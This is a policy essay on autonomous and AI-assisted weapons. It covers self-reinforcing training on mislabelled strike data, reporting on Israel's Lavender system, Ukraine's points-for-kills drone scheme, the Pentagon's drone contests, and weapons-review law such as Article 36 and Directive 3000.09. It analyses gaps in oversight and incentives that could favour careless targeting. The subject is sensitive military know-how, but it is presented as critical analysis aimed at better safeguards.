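Training has a further problem when the labels come from the weapon's own strikes. In an invented example, a drone attacks anyone it rates as more than 50% likely to be a combatant. Its training data include 100 men carrying metal tubes, 60 of them combatants, so it rates a man with a tube as 60% likely to be a combatant and attacks him. The army then moves the drone to a farming district where only 20 of every 100 men with tubes are combatants and the rest are carrying irrigation pipe. The drone kills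 100 men with tubes there.

If the army records all the dead as combatants, the data now show 160 combatants among 200 men with tubes. After retraining, the drone's estimate of the chance that a man with a tube is a combatant rises to 80%, while the army's records show no wrongful strikes. With correct labels, the data would show 80 combatants among the 200 men, or 40%, and the drone would stop attacking men with tubes.

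Partial detection may not be enough to reverse this. The drone killed 80 civilians, and the army has to find and relabel more than 60 of them to bring the estimate below 50%. If it finds and relabels only half, the retrained drone's estimate is still 60%, where it started. This requirement is in one way easier to meet than the elimination condition, since the army has to know who most of the dead men were but doesn't have to settle whose fault their deaths were.

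When the drone breaks off an attack, there is usually no record of whether the person it spared was a soldier or a farmer, because nobody goes to find out. The new data therefore come almost entirely from cases where the drone decided to attack.

An army can avoid retraining a weapon on its own mistakes by sending people to identify the dead, or by using only examples that someone has checked independently. Video of each claimed hit helps verify strikes on vehicles, but it often can't show whether a dead man was a fighter. Checking who was killed is slow, and it is hardest behind enemy lines.

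### Lavender

Detecting wrongful strikes doesn't help if the people in charge accept the error rate. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets. It did not fire at anyone, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

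According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on features they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

About two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred of these names by hand. It found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. The army often bombed the men at home, and was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant.

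An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. The share who were unlawful targets may have been higher than 10%, because the check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civilian government. A source who had worked with the data scientists behind Lavender said that the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the check used the same loose definition, it would have counted such workers as correctly marked.

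The main obstacle to meeting the elimination condition was a penalty close to zero, rather than a low detection rate. The army had already measured the system's average error, but the officers wanted many targets quickly and had decided that one mistake in ten was acceptable. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army also dropped its usual damage assessments after strikes on junior militants, so it often didn't know whether the intended man was dead or how many others had died with him.

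The army denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal requirements. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of AI at the army's intelligence unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool that found new suspects by their resemblance to known ones. But the 90% figure and the claim of 20-second checks still come from unnamed sources.

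Later reporting has supported part of the account. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and said that it still followed the law.

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the listed fighters made up roughly 17% of them. The true share of fighters was probably higher, because the database could include only people the army had identified. The army said the figures were wrong but did not say which ones.

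Units in the field were apparently less careful than the people who kept the database. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," an intelligence source told the reporters. The source added that one brigade's reports implied it had killed twice as many Hamas operatives as there were in its area. No public evidence shows which records, if any, the army used to retrain Lavender. If the army used the brigade's reports, it would have trained Lavender on data that counted nearly everyone it killed as a militant.

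## Buying drones by combat points and test scores

Ukraine and the United States both use scores to choose some of their attack drones. Ukrainian units earn points for filmed hits and spend them on more equipment. The Pentagon tests competing drones in staged missions and gives the largest orders to the highest-ranked makers. Both scores are partly public, so outsiders can check whether attacking the wrong person lowers the score.

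Most of the drones in both programmes have a pilot or steer themselves only to a target that an operator has picked, so the programmes can't show how autonomous weapons fare in competition. But the scores reflect what buyers have decided to count, and buyers would probably start from the same scores if they had autonomous weapons to compare.

### From a video to a new drone

Ukraine launched its scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, in 2025 after a trial in 2024. A unit that hits a Russian tank uploads the video. Analysts in Kyiv check the footage, decide whether the unit damaged or destroyed the tank, and award points, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The unit can spend the points on Brave1 Market, a government website with more than 1,600 products. It orders directly from the manufacturer and the state pays. The defence analyst Christian Mölling points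 out in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* that soldiers receive no prize money.

In the first nine months of 2026, units ordered more than 590,000 drones through the website, according to defence ministry figures in *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026). Travis Metz, who manages the American programme, estimated at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March that Ukraine would build about 500,000 drones a month this year (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). If he is right, about one new drone in eight is ordered through Brave1 Market. Not all of these orders use points, since units can also buy with money.

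Units order interceptors most often, and these pose little danger to civilians because they attack other drones. FPV drones come second, but orders for fixed-wing attack drones have grown fastest, peaking at six times their January level. Armies have more reason to make these long-range drones autonomous than any other kind.

The points go to units, so the scheme selects drone designs only indirectly. A unit that earns points with a drone can use them to buy more of the same design. Manufacturers can see live figures for their products, including each drone's rank, how many missions it has completed and which units use it most. A manufacturer can redesign a drone that is falling in the ranking, so the scheme affects the transmission term of the Price equation as well as the selection term.

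The ranking is a noisy measure of drone quality. Mölling notes that a drone's hits may be due to experienced pilots or easy conditions, and that outsiders can't tell how far the official figures correct for this. Soldiers also tend to stick with brands they know, and a mediocre drone can do well for years if the best units happen to like it. Units on busy parts of the front see more targets, so they earn more points whatever they fly.

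Under rules presented in March, the government is also supposed to use the data on orders and combat reports when it chooses drones to buy in bulk outside the website. It plans to reserve a fifth of the bulk-purchase budget for new technology, because new drones have no record yet.

### The price of a soldier

The government sets the point values to match its military priorities. When the BBC described the scheme, destroying a rocket launcher earned up to 50 points, destroying a tank 40 and damaging a tank 20. Killing a Russian soldier earned 6, up from an earlier 2. The government doubled this to 12 in autumn 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes for kills*. Killing an enemy drone pilot now earns twice as many points as killing an infantryman. The current list of values is classified.

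The table shows how much these changes matter for an example drone that costs 43 points, if a tank is always worth 40.

| Points for killing a soldier | Kills worth at least as much as a tank | Kills needed to buy the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |

If a drone still requires the same number of points, raising the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12 halves the number of kills needed to get one. Units that are good at killing soldiers can then replace their drones faster and kill more soldiers. The change also shifts the reward from tanks towards people, who are much harder for software to classify. This would favour autonomous drones that are good at telling soldiers from civilians, but it might also favour drones that just attack more people.

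Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the agency behind the scheme, says the change was a response to battlefield conditions. Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC that he can see motivation change when the values change. Officials reported that Ukrainian drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in one month of spring 2026, the highest toll in at least several months. Russia's willingness to send masses of infantry forward contributed to that toll, and the points may have too, but the figures don't show how much of it was due to either.

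Units earn extra points for using drones and ground robots in new ways. *Army of Drones.Bonus programme expanded to snipers and short-range air defence* reports that these points come from a multiplier but doesn't give its size. If it were 1.5, a new method that got 0.40 hits per sortie would earn as many points as an established one that got 0.60. This gives good new methods time to improve. If the defence ministry relaxed its ban on full autonomy and treated drones that select their own targets as a new method, the multiplier could also favour them over established methods that hit more often.

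Some of the largest rewards are for keeping people alive. Capturing a Russian soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, one of the analysts told the BBC, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) reports that evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot earns more points than hitting an infantry position.

The bonus for captures gives units a selfish reason to accept surrender. If a kill earns 12 points and a capture still earns ten times as much, a prisoner earns the unit 120. Holding fire then earns more points on average whenever the chance of capturing the soldier is above one in ten. A pilot who sees a soldier raise his hands can break off the attack and ask someone to collect him. A drone operating without a pilot can't do that unless its software recognises surrender, so the bonus counts slightly against such drones. The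 bonus doesn't protect civilians, because units get no points for sparing them.

### What a wrongful strike costs

The BBC and The Washington Post describe the scheme at length, and neither mentions deducting points for harming civilians, hitting Ukrainian troops or attacking someone who is surrendering. The point values are classified, so such a deduction could exist without outsiders knowing.

The video check might have some of the same effect. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, and an analyst who sees a drone hit a tractor should award no points. The unit then loses only the drone, as it would if the drone had missed.

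Suppose one unit flies the careful design from the earlier example and another flies the careless one, each for 1,000 sorties, at 12 points per hit. The careful design gets 600 hits and earns 7,200 points. The careless one gets 660 hits and earns 7,920 points. It also makes 50 wrongful strikes, which earn nothing. The unit with the careless design finishes 720 points ahead, enough to buy 16 more of the 43-point drones.

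The check also covers only the videos units submit. A crew that realises it has hit a tractor has no reason to upload the video. Other wrongful strikes may earn points by mistake, since footage of a man crossing a field doesn't always show whether he is a soldier.

Even good footage can fail to show whether a soldier was trying to surrender. In April 2026, a drone from Ukraine's Spartan Brigade flew at a Russian soldier in a field, who noticed it only when it had almost reached him. He threw his hands above his head and began to run, and the video cut out. A second drone filmed him lying motionless. The brigade submitted both videos for points. The soldier may have been trying to surrender or may have panicked. The Washington Post does not report how the analysts ruled or whether they considered surrender.

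Still, two videos of every claimed hit make an unusually good record. If someone searched the videos for wrongful strikes, they could detect a fairly high share of those among the claimed hits. The rule also puts drones that attack without a video link at a disadvantage, because they can earn points only if other drones film the result.

### Soldiers who chase points

The BBC contacted more than a dozen Ukrainian units and got mixed reactions. A soldier called Volodymyr said the scheme helps replace lost equipment, and another, with the callsign Jack, called it decent motivation for exhausted men. A third, Dymytro, complained that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately attack vehicles that are already disabled.

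Al-Majdalani sees such behaviour as an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Pilots may attack whatever earns the most points, even if it matters little to the battle, and send several drones after the same vehicle. Less visible work such as reconnaissance and repair gets neglected. Defenders of the points system can answer that the government keeps adjusting the rules. Units now also earn points for reconnaissance, deliveries and evacuations.

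These complaints are mostly about waste, but the same incentive could endanger civilians. A unit gains 12 points if analysts accept that a man it killed was a soldier, and nothing if they decide he was a farmer. If they mistake a farmer for a soldier, any recognition software trained on the accepted videos would learn from the wrong label. The analysts in Kyiv provide some protection because they don't get the points, but they review thousands of hits a day and may miss errors.

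The best argument for the scheme is that its point values are easy to change. The number of points awarded for a soldier has risen sixfold, and deducting points for wrongful strikes would require only another change to the list, though enforcing the deduction would be harder.

### The Pentagon's Gauntlets

The US Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion plan to buy more than 200,000 small one-way attack drones. It runs four main contests, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. The Pentagon announces prices and quantities in advance, so makers compete on performance and production rather than price.

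The first Gauntlet began in February 2026 at Fort Benning in Georgia, with about 25 companies. Military operators trained for two hours on each drone before trying to hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away and then searching for targets in an urban area. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that evaluators scored strike accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. The operators also rated the drones. According to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Metz said that their answers to one question, whether they would take the drone to battle, correlated with all the other data. The final score out of 100 also reflected how many drones the company could produce.

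Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, won with 99.3 points, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The American firm Neros came second with 87.5. Eleven companies received orders, and the lowest-ranked of them scored 70.

The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, had separate rankings for long-range attacks (deep strike) and fighting in and around buildings (close quarters). Perennial Autonomy won the deep strike ranking and Neros won the close quarters ranking (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

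| | First Gauntlet | Second Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|
| Longest strike planned | 10 km | 20 km |
| Deliberate jamming | Almost certainly none | Planned throughout |
| Operator training | 2 hours | About 3 days |
| Companies that won orders | 11 | 9 |
| Drones to be ordered | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |
| Order for first place | Up to 2,500 | 8,000 in each ranking |

A company's rank determines the size of its order. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to the second round, listed orders of 8,000 drones for first place in each ranking, 7,000 for second and so on down to 4,000 for fifth. Neros also came third in deep strike, so it won orders for 14,000 drones in total, according to Military Times.

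A maker that slips from fifth place to sixth gets no order, even if its score is only a fraction of a point lower. At the fixed price of $4,500 for a long-range drone, it loses $18 million in sales. This selection is much sharper than in the earlier example, where a slightly worse design lost its share of orders gradually. A maker that set its drone to break off when unsure of a target could lose the whole order if the drone scored a few fewer hits as a result.

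Drones improved quickly between the two rounds. Officials said only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet, whereas all 11 long-range models in the second reached 15. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts individual drones, the second counts models, and the terrain was different. Some of the improvement also came from screening. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that 79 systems entered the qualifying event and 23 models went on to the second Gauntlet. But many of the companies had returned from the first round, and some had probably fixed their drones in the intervening six months to earn a better score.

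### Trees in Georgia

Jamming may not explain why Skycutter's drone, which was controlled through a fibre-optic cable, beat its rivals in the first Gauntlet. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the long-range test as having no jamming, and Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the round explicitly left out resistance to counter-drone measures. However, West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, had told the Senate beforehand that counter-drone measures would increase with each phase, so the first phase may have included some.

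Metz's testimony after the event supports the second version. He told senators that the Georgia forest was a very difficult place for radio, and described testing against denied communications and satellite navigation as part of the second round. Zoldi's later account of Metz's remarks describes the pine canopy as an unintended source of stress on the radio links. So the radio-controlled drones almost certainly had trouble because of the trees, not deliberate jamming. Skycutter's 99.3 points show how useful a cable is when trees block the signal, but they don't measure how well it resists jamming.

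The second Gauntlet reduced the advantage of fibre-optic cables. S2MARTS required every drone to have a wireless link and planned to test fibre-optic drones with and without their cables. Makers offering fibre would have to supply it with only 10% of their drones. The aim was to keep drones from depending on a single means of communication, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Skycutter came fourth in deep strike and won no order in close quarters. The results don't show whether it did worse than in the first Gauntlet because of the new rule, tougher competition or something else.

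The rule was sensible because cables snag easily. But the first test happened to reward a design that keeps a person in control, while the second gave makers more reason to rely on software when the link fails.

### Rewarding target recognition

The second invitation listed features that the Pentagon thought might indicate an effective drone, including automatic target recognition (software that finds likely targets in the camera image), control of several drones by one operator, and the ability to continue a mission after losing the command link. None was compulsory, but S2MARTS suggested that doing even one of them well could be a "key differentiator". It expected drones with such features to do better than simple ones flown by hand throughout. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports an earlier description of the features as giving a meaningful advantage.

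Target recognition alone doesn't make a drone autonomous, because the operator may still choose the target. Neros says its winning drone, the Archer AI, flies itself to a target the operator has selected, which is terminal guidance. Perennial advertises "precise, autonomous engagement", which could mean either terminal guidance or a drone choosing its own target. The results are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon's score favours terminal guidance, but weak evidence that it favours autonomous target selection.

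Metz was asked at the Senate hearing about the danger of miscalculation with large numbers of autonomous systems. He said that operators would be on the loop 100% of the time and that Pentagon lawyers were involved at every step. The first claim is hard to reconcile with giving credit to a drone that keeps operating after its link is cut, at least if the drone is still searching for a target at that point.

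### Civilians in the test

S2MARTS's request doesn't mention civilians or decoys. Operators in the long-range scenarios had to identify enemy vehicles and command posts correctly, so attacking the wrong object presumably lowered a drone's accuracy score. But the score might have dropped by the same amount whether the drone hit an empty field or a family car. The Pentagon kept the full scenarios from the makers and doesn't publish its scoring formula, so the scenarios might still have included civilian figures or dummy vehicles. Harper's account of the results doesn't mention any.

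Leaving civilian figures out of the test is reasonable when a pilot chooses the target. The pilot then has most of the responsibility for sparing civilians, so including the figures would mainly test the pilots. The drone matters less, although a blurred picture or a rushed approach makes mistakes more likely. This defence weakens as the Pentagon rewards software that finds targets itself.

The second Gauntlet was large enough to expose some careless software. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models, or about 81 per model. If each sortie had offered a chance to attack a civilian figure, a model that did so 5% of the time would have had a 98% chance of being caught at least once, compared with about 8% for a model that did so once in 1,000 sorties.

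The programme already has strict rules on parts, delivery and warhead safety, but the Pentagon has published no penalty for attacking the wrong person. A drone with a Chinese motor or battery cannot win an order, however many targets it hits. If a maker delivers late, the Pentagon cuts its payment by 20%, and after eight months it can cancel the rest. Live warheads need either approval from a military safety board or a waiver.

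### Adding one penalty

Ukraine's points can select against drones that crash, miss or arrive late, and the American score against drones that are inaccurate, slow to find a target or hard to use. The operator ratings probably also count against drones that endanger their own side, because a soldier deciding whether to take a drone to battle will think about where it might dive if something goes wrong. The soldier has less personal reason to worry about a farmer ten kilometres away. Neither score's published rules treat killing that farmer as worse than missing.

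Deducting points for wrongful strikes could change this, and the deduction would be much easier to apply in a test than in combat. Testers know which figures are civilians and which drone attacked them, so they would detect nearly every wrongful strike. Over 81 sorties, the careless design in the earlier example would get about five more hits than the careful one and make about four wrongful strikes. The elimination condition then requires a deduction of more than 1.2 hits for each wrongful strike. A deduction of two hits would put the careful drone ahead, and if the scores were near the cutoff, that could decide which maker gets an order for 4,000 drones.

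On the battlefield, the deduction for a wrongful strike has to be large enough to offset the wrongful strikes that nobody traces. If Ukraine traced one in ten and a kill earned 12 points, the deduction would have to exceed 144 points, more than a unit earns for destroying three tanks. If it traced half, about 29 points would be enough. But the units hold the videos, so a large deduction would give them a strong reason to hide their mistakes. Ukraine would probably need to collect footage of every strike automatically, including strikes for which no unit claims points.

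The deduction would also have to count against the drone's design, not only the unit that flew it. Brave1 Market already shows makers how many missions their products have completed. Listing wrongful strikes per mission next to that figure would help buyers avoid careless designs and show makers what to fix. Some of those strikes would still be the pilot's fault, so comparing drones flown by the same units would be fairer.

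A test measures only the situations that the testers stage and the software that the drone has that day. Metz told senators that companies may retrain the models inside these drones every night or every week, while delivery of a second-round order can take five months. A drone that spared every civilian figure in an August test could therefore choose targets differently by the time the last drones in the order reach the troops, and the Pentagon would have to test the new software to detect the change. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* lists a software safety programme for armed drones among the third-round documents, and that programme could include repeated tests of target choice.

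## Legal reviews and approval before a weapon is fielded

Ukraine's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack excludes a design before anyone compares it with its rivals, however many targets the design hits. The defence ministry could decline to expand the 2024 quadcopter trial without showing that the drones performed badly.

A score that penalizes wrongful strikes still lets a maker offset them with more hits. In the earlier example, the careless drone loses ground only if d × c exceeds 1.2. If a better seeker raises its hits per sortie from 0.66 to 0.75, d × c has to exceed 3. An approval rule that allows at most one wrongful strike per 200 sorties would reject the drone in both cases, assuming the testers measure its error rate correctly. But the people who apply the rule usually work for the army that wants the weapon.

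### Reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I contains the main international rule on reviewing new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts such a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel and India have not, although the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since the 1970s.

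The reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind. The reviewer then applies general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles might pass for use in open desert but fail for use in a city. In that case, the state can buy the drone and restrict where it flies.

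The treaty leaves the review procedure to each state. It doesn't require an independent reviewer or publication of the result. At most a few dozen states are publicly known to hold these reviews regularly. Others may hold them in secret, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

Autonomy makes the reviewer's job harder. A soldier chooses whom to shoot with a rifle, so the reviewer can leave the soldier to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. If the weapon selects the target, the reviewer needs evidence of how well it selects, and that evidence comes from tests of one version of the software.

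Lawyers generally agree that a significant modification needs a new review, but the software may change faster than anyone can test it. If the makers of all 23 drones in the Pentagon's second Gauntlet retrained them weekly, as Metz told senators they may, they would produce about 1,200 new versions a year. Five or six lawyers could keep up by each reviewing one version a day. But repeating the contest's 1,858 test sorties every week would take about 97,000 sorties a year. Hiring more lawyers would therefore not keep the reviews current, because the problem is mainly testing.

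### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, in addition to the ordinary American legal review. The table applies the directive's rules to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area for soldiers and attacks them | Yes | It selects its own targets |
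| The same drone with an added mode for a pilot | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Approved truck-hunting drone, retrained to attack soldiers | Yes | The targets differ substantially from those approved |
| Drone with terminal guidance | No | An operator selects the target |
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship under supervision | No | It defends people against incoming objects |
| Automatic jammer used against drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

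A weapon that needs approval must get it twice. For the first approval, before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They verify that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will break off or request an operator's input if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

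Before troops receive the weapon, the acquisition chief takes the research chief's place among the reviewing officials, who now examine results. Testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The makers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The officials also verify that operators have suitable training, that someone will monitor changes in how and where troops use the weapon, and that the full legal review is complete.

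The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is a looser standard than making as few mistakes as possible. Some allowance is unavoidable, since a drone that never attacked would be safe but have no military use. But the allowance lets military value back into the decision. If officials accept more mistakes from a drone because it destroys more tanks, the review starts to let military performance offset mistakes instead of working as a pass-or-fail test.

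Under the directive, later software must pass tests, preferably simulations where feasible, showing that its safety features still work. Senior officials must approve the weapon again only if the changes go substantially beyond what was approved. Suppose a drone initially attacks when it is 90% sure of its target, and each weekly update lowers that threshold by half a percentage point. Each update looks unimportant, but after a year the drone attacks at 64%. The directive's baseline is the weapon as approved, so this drift should trigger a new review, provided that someone compares the current threshold with the original.

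### Human judgement, intentions and waivers

The directive's best-known phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders and operators must be able to exercise when a weapon uses force. In practice, a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. An officer could meet this standard by studying a stretch of front, judging that only soldiers are there and releasing a hunting drone, without seeing any of the people the drone kills.

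The directive therefore does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive gives officials reasons to reject a weapon but leaves the decision to them.

The exemption for weapons with an operator also depends on the Pentagon's intent. A drone counts as semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, whereas the chair of the UN expert group would classify the same drone by what it can do. A drone with terminal guidance might therefore skip the senior review even if its software could also find and select targets on its own. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify the drone for that purpose without approval, but by then the troops already have it.

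The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review, so these should still apply. But the deputy secretary has strong reasons to want weapons quickly. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding all the Pentagon's unmanned systems, and this manager reports to the deputy secretary. The manager can't request a waiver directly, since the request must come from the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries.

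Reporting rules help Congress learn which autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved, but they don't give it a veto. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. Through 2029, the secretary must also send them a yearly report on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. AGORA lists a legislative provision on notice of waivers too, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

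### The US memos of 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memos that set out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. One memo was a new AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that this strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The strategy also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, a demand behind the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

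The requirement stayed in force, at least formally. The Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy in March, and in June the president ordered an update to the directive that contains it. The criticism is more convincing about the Pentagon's priorities. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that studies weapons policy, the memo implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

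The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", Bloomberg News reported. That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

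The Joint Staff said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Three months earlier, the manager of the drone programme had promised the Senate only that operators would be on the loop. The official may have described current practice accurately, but the directive requires less, so the Pentagon could abandon the practice without breaking its own rules.

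On June 5, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested, and says precise operations can reduce harm to civilians. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but the memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". The Pentagon must review the directive every year.

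Critics worried about haste. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a letter to Hegseth that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul.

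The deadline passed on September 3, and no updated directive appears to have been made public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, or it may be late. Until a new version is published, the 2023 directive is the best public guide to the rules, and the public can't tell whether the written review requirements have become weaker or stronger.

Congress may write the existing review process into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from abolishing it by memo. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapon, and that the weapon record how it chose its targets. The Republican majority accepted this text, which follows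 a Democratic proposal, and also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### British policy

The United Kingdom has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons even if its ministers object to the delay. Its rule on human involvement is only a policy. The 2022 version calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets.

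British officials have considered loosening this. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove humans from the process when necessary because its adversaries won't observe the same limits (reported by the Greek news site in.gr, May 2026). He said this was consistent with existing policy, which seems right, since "context-appropriate" sets no minimum level of human involvement. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) nevertheless describes officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets.

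Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* reports that Britain had recently told a UN body it had no autonomous weapons that operate without human supervision and no plans to develop any. That statement leaves room for weapons with a human on the loop. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says a new government has since increased its commitment to military AI. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, British reviewers can't easily learn whether a weapon they approved later killed the wrong people.

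The British and American rules on human involvement are similarly flexible, but a treaty requires Britain to conduct legal reviews, while the United States conducts them under its own policy, which it could change. Britain would have to leave the treaty to end its reviews. However, the treaty does not address whether a human must choose the target.

### Which faults a review can catch

These reviews are best at catching misidentification. Testers can count how often a drone attacks the wrong figures, although detecting rare errors requires very large tests. Software that works on a battlefield full of soldiers may fail in a town full of civilians, so the American rules require a new approval when the intended environment changes substantially. Commanders must also use the weapon as officials approved it.

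Unlawful target criteria are harder to catch. The directive defines an unintended engagement largely by what commanders or operators wanted. If an officer sets a drone to attack every man of fighting age, and it does so, those deaths are what the officer intended. A lawyer should reject the drone if this rule is built into it. But if troops load the target criteria before each mission, the lawyer may see the drone only with lawful settings. The reviewers could require the maker to lock some settings, but that would make the drone less adaptable.

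The level of civilian harm that an army accepts raises a similar problem. A review can check whether the drone estimates deaths accurately and obeys the limit it receives, but that limit may come from an order given during the war, as it did in Gaza. The systems that apply such decisions to thousands of strikes may also not need weapons approval, because the American directive covers only weapons. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, programs like Maven would come much closer to needing approval.

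An approval process can rule out weapons that act without human judgement, as Ukraine's ban does for the final stage of an attack. The American directive could do the same if officials decided that "appropriate" judgement means a person approving each killing, but the definition they have chosen allows a hunting drone to be approved.

### Pressure on the reviewers

Competition can weaken a legal review without changing its rules. If one of ten drone designs has a fault, reviewers can reject it and the army will buy the other nine. If all ten fail to recognise surrender, rejecting them leaves the army with no hunting drones. Competition can't remove a fault that all the designs share, so legal review could do the most good in these cases, but the pressure to accept the fault is also greatest.

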